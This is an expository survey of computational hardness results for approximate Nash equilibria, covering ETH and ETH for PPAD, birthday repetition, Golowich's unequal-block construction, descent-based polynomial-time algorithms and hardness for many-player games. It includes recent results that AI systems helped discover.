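3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether r true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have the value specified for it. The original exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(o(r)) steps, where the exponent o(r) grows more slowly than r.

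ETH for PPAD makes a similar claim about end-of-line. If the two programs have total size s, the hypothesis is that finding another end takes at least

2^(s/(log s)^c)

steps for some constant c. The power of log s in the exponent looks like a technicality, but it turned out to matter.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered. The algorithm also counts the solutions, and its proof has a computer-checked version in Lean. The refutation has no practical effect on solving 3-SAT. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm uses exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

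Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithms do not contradict ETH for PPAD. The algorithms reduce the exponent only by powers of its logarithm, which the hypothesis allows. Without that allowance, the hypothesis would now be false too, because the new algorithms solve end-of-line in 2^(o(s)) steps. They can do this because a computer only needs to run the two programs a few times to check a proposed end of a line, so finding an end can be written as a 3-SAT problem with a number of variables proportional to s.

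### The lower bound for a fixed error

Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, under ETH for PPAD, there is a constant ε₀ > 0 for which exhaustive search is nearly the best possible method. For any fixed ξ > 0, no deterministic algorithm finds an ε₀-equilibrium of every two-player game in

m^((log m)^(1−ξ))

steps. The search takes m^(O(log m)), so at most a small power of log m in the exponent is left to gain.

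One way to prove such a bound is to encode a hard many-player game in a two-player game. Suppose the many-player game has b players on each of two sides, each with two actions and at most three neighbours, all on the other side. In the two-player game, one player controls the left side and the other controls the right. Each chooses a block of t players from their side and an action for every player in the block. The payoffs come from the links between the two blocks.

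If the players choose their blocks at random, the blocks contain up to 3t²/b linked pairs on average, so a t close to √b gives a few links to test. The method is called birthday repetition because a group of 23 people is likely to contain a shared birthday for the same reason. The number of actions m is roughly b^t, so b is about (log m)², ignoring factors of log b. If solving the small game takes about 2^b steps, solving the large one takes about m^(log m) steps.

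The large players' payoffs average over many small players, so an approximate equilibrium of the large game ensures only that most of the small players are close to a best reply. The reduction therefore needs a small game in which even this weaker kind of equilibrium is hard to find. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that end-of-line with programs of size s can be turned into such a game with at most s times a power of log s players. They called the conjecture PCP for PPAD, after a theorem that satisfying most of the conditions in 3-SAT can be as hard as satisfying all of them.

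Rubinstein avoided the conjecture by using error-correcting codes to build a more elaborate starting game, so the 2016 theorem depends only on ETH for PPAD. Other results do depend on the conjecture, including the hardness result for weak equilibria on networks with three neighbours per player.

OpenAI proved PCP for PPAD in September 2026. The proof appears as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the mathematics that OpenAI released in October. Some researchers still treat the statement as an assumption. For example, *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), also from October, proves a hardness result conditional on it.

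### Equilibria with a high total payoff

In 2015, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein proved a related lower bound in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium in n^(o(log n))-time breaks the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. It applies to the harder task of finding an ε-equilibrium whose total payoff is close to that of the best equilibrium. Exhaustive search can do this in quasi-polynomial time, because sampling approximately preserves the payoffs.

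An ε-equilibrium always exists, but one with a total payoff above a given threshold may not. The task can therefore encode a yes-or-no problem such as 3-SAT, so a hardness result needs no assumption about PPAD. Braverman and colleagues show that, for some constant ε, a polynomial-time algorithm for this task would solve 3-SAT with r variables in about 2^(√r) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

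They took this as evidence that no such algorithm exists, since one would contradict ETH. ETH is now known to be false, but their argument is still nearly as strong. The new algorithms for 3-SAT divide the exponent by only a power of log r, while a polynomial-time algorithm for the best equilibrium would reduce the exponent to about √r.

### Why equal blocks lose a factor

By the sampling bound, exhaustive search takes m^(O(log m/ε²)) steps. Rubinstein's theorem accounts for the log m in the exponent but not the 1/ε², because it concerns a single fixed error. Birthday repetition also works when the error tends to 0 as m grows, but it shows only that about m^(log m/ε) steps are necessary. At ε = 0.01, the two exponents differ by a factor of about 100.

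The loss occurs because most pairs of blocks have no link when t is much smaller than √b. A small player who could gain a constant amount in the original game then changes the large players' payoffs by only about t²/b. An ε-equilibrium of the large game is informative about the small one only if ε is at most of order t²/b, so t has to be about √(εb). Since log m is about t, the largest small game that fits has b of order (log m)²/ε, and 2^b is m^(log m/ε).

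Golowich recovered the missing factor in September 2026, with results generated by the AI model GPT-5.6. The construction divides the left side into t large blocks of h small players each, and the right side into h small blocks of t players each, with t·h close to b. This gives about as many pairs of blocks as there are small players on a side. One can choose the blocks so that no pair has more than a constant number of links, and no links are wasted on empty pairs.

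The difficulty is that a block of h small players has 2^h combinations of actions, which is far too many. Golowich gives the left player a short list of combinations instead. If we write each small player's two actions as +1 and −1, a mixed strategy over the list gives every small player in the block an average between −1 and 1. A list of h⁴ · 2^t combinations can produce every set of averages between −ρ and ρ, where

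ρ = ¼ · √(t/h).

A small case shows how this is possible. With four small players, keep only the eight combinations that have an even number of −1s. The combination (−1, 1, 1, 1) is not among them, but the average of

(1, 1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, −1, 1), (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1)

is (−½, ½, ½, ½). The short list thus represents the missing combination at half its size. In fact, these eight combinations can represent every combination at half size.

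Shrinking the averages also shrinks the incentives, but by less than sparse links do. As h is about b/t, ρ is about t/(4√b), compared with t²/b before. For instance, take b = 10,240, t = 10 and h = 1,024. A complete list for a left block would have 2^1,024 combinations, while the short list has 2^50. Incentives shrink to about 2.5% of their original size, compared with 1% for equal blocks of ten, and the advantage grows with b. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the two constructions compare as follows:

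| | Equal blocks | Unequal blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of left and right blocks | t and t | b/t and t |
| Scale of incentives | t²/b | t/√b |
| Size needed for error ε | t = √(εb) | t = ε√b |
| Largest b that fits in m actions | (log m)²/ε | (log m)²/ε² |
| Steps required | m^(log m/ε) | m^(log m/ε²) |

The large players might not follow this plan. The left player might favour some blocks, or use combinations whose averages exceed ρ, which the list allows in some directions. Golowich therefore adds actions that let the right player profit from either deviation, and similar actions that let the left player profit if the right player favours some blocks. A further payoff, like that of matching pennies, ensures that in any approximate equilibrium each player uses the main actions at least a quarter of the time and the additional actions at least a quarter of the time.

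### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers errors ε that tend to 0 as m grows, but more slowly than 1/√m, and that do not fall abruptly from one m to the next. For every constant c > 0, it rules out an algorithm that takes

m^((log m/ε²)^(1−c))

steps. Golowich assumes that there are constants ε and δ for which finding a weak equilibrium takes 2^b steps, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, in networks with b players on each side, two actions per player and at most three neighbours each. This assumption follows from PCP for PPAD and ETH for PPAD together. With the first now proved, only the second remains unproved.

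The lower limit of about 1/√m is close to where the sampling search stops being useful. At ε = 1/√m, the exponent log m/ε² equals m · log m, so the sampling search has more cases than the exact search over pairs of supports, which has about 4^m.

Golowich proves a similar bound for free games, in which two cooperating players answer independent random questions and a referee checks their answers. The theorem assumes the original ETH, which OpenAI refuted the following month. But the proof also works under the weaker assumption that 3-SAT requires more than 2^(r^(1−η)) steps for every η > 0, which the new algorithms do not contradict.

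### Polynomial-time algorithms for larger errors

None of these lower bounds rules out fast algorithms for moderate errors. In 2006, Kontogiannis, Panagopoulou and Spirakis achieved an error of 0.75 in polynomial time, and the two-action construction of Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou lowered it to 0.5. In 2007, Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou reached 0.382, Bosse, Byrka and Markakis reached 0.364, and Tsaknakis and Spirakis reached 0.3393. The next improvement came fifteen years later, when Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis achieved 1/3. In October 2026, Li and Li reached about 0.30954 in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. Several of these algorithms add an arbitrarily small amount to the stated error.

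The last three records all come from a descent method. For a profile (x, y), let f be the most that either player can gain by deviating. The algorithm starts at any profile and repeatedly uses linear programming to find a direction that reduces f, then moves both strategies in that direction. It stops when no small step in any direction reduces f appreciably. Such a stationary point need not be an equilibrium, because f can have local minima above 0.

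Even so, a stationary point cannot be very bad. The final linear program also produces a best reply x̂ to y, a best reply ŷ to x, and a weight ρ between 0 and 1. Moving only player 2 towards ŷ doesn't reduce f, and neither does moving only player 1 towards x̂. Apart from a small numerical error, these two facts give

- f ≤ ρ · α, where α = u₁(x̂, ŷ) − u₁(x, ŷ),
- f ≤ (1 − ρ) · β, where β = u₂(x̂, ŷ) − u₂(x̂, y).

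Both α and β are at most 1, and either ρ or 1 − ρ is at most 1/2, so f is at most 1/2.

If f is close to 1/2, then α and β must both be close to 1. Each player then earns almost 1 at (x̂, ŷ), so neither has much to gain by leaving that profile. The algorithm can therefore return whichever of the two profiles has the smaller error. Suppose that α is the smaller of the two differences. The best choice of ρ for keeping f high makes the two bounds equal, which gives

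f ≤ αβ/(α + β) ≤ α/(1 + α).

The error at (x̂, ŷ) is at most 1 − α. Both bounds are about 0.382 when α ≈ 0.618, so simply choosing between the two profiles matches the 2007 result of Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou.

Tsaknakis and Spirakis get a better approximation by mixing the strategies from the descent instead of only choosing between profiles, and Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis improve the mixture. Their algorithms guarantee 0.3393 and 1/3 respectively, but do no better than that in some games, so improving the guarantee further required a different way of constructing the final strategies.

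Li and Li keep the descent and add two mixing operations from their work on analysing such algorithms automatically. Their framework, LegoNE, describes an algorithm as a sequence of standard steps, such as finding a best reply or mixing two strategies. It replaces every expected payoff with an unknown number and every step with inequalities that these numbers must satisfy. The largest error that the inequalities allow is an upper bound on the algorithm's error in every game, however many actions the game has.

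The AI system OpenAI Codex proposed and refined candidate algorithms within this framework and developed the proof of the new guarantee. Li and Li began the work after corresponding with Davit Gondauri, whose preprint reported a guarantee that improved on 1/3 by 7.5 · 10^(−45).

This leaves a wide range of errors for which nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Rubinstein's proof gives no explicit value for ε₀, which would be extremely small. At an error of 0.25, for instance, exhaustive search still has the best known running-time guarantee for general two-player games, which is quasi-polynomial, but no theorem that assumes ETH for PPAD rules out a fast algorithm.

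### Hardness at every error below 1

The ε guaranteed by known polynomial-time algorithms approaches 1 as the number of players grows. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues showed that, assuming ETH for PPAD, no fixed ε below 1 can be achieved in polynomial time for every fixed number of players. Under this assumption, for every ε < 1 there is a fixed number of players n for which finding an ε-equilibrium requires quasi-polynomial time in the size of the payoff table.

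This is true even if the players are interchangeable, every payoff is 0 or 1, and a fixed fraction of the players, say 99%, may violate the equilibrium condition. Arieli and Babichenko's polynomial-time search for weak equilibria requires the number of actions to be fixed, whereas here the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, so the two results are consistent.

The proof turns any two-player game G into a game with n players. Each of the n players submits a list of T pairs of actions from G, one pair for each round of a filter, and every list starts with the same weight. In each round, the current pairs form a weighted mixture of actions for each player of G. A pair's score is the average of what its two actions earn against the opposing mixtures. The filter then reduces the weights of low-scoring lists until the total weight has fallen to a fixed fraction q of its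 previous value. At the end, a player gets 1 if their list has kept its full weight and 0 otherwise.

After T rounds, the total weight is q^T times its original value, so the players' average payoff is at most q^T. With q = 0.95 and T = 60, this is below 0.05. If the mixtures are never close to an equilibrium of G, then in every round a substantial share of the weight lies on pairs that score well below the best one. The filter removes less weight than that, so it removes none from the best pair. A player who submitted the best pair for every round would almost always get 1.

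The players could therefore gain almost 1 on average at any such profile, so it is not an ε-equilibrium. This means that at every ε-equilibrium of the new game, the mixtures of some round form an approximate equilibrium of G. Deng and colleagues find that round in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for the n-player game would give a fast algorithm for G.

The proof uses sampling to handle the players' random choices of lists. With many players, the resulting weights differ from their expected values by errors of order 1/√n. The required n does not depend on the number of actions in G, because the proof has to control the payoff of only one deviation.

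A hardness result needs more players as ε approaches 1. Polynomial-time algorithms already achieve an error just above 8/9 with ten players, so ε = 0.9 needs at least 11. Deng and colleagues require a number of players that grows slightly faster than any fixed power of 1/(1 − ε), and they leave open whether growth in proportion to 1/(1 − ε) would be enough. Their constants are also so large that, even if finding a 0.1-equilibrium of a two-player game were already hard, their estimates for ε = 0.5 would require a number of players with hundreds of digits.
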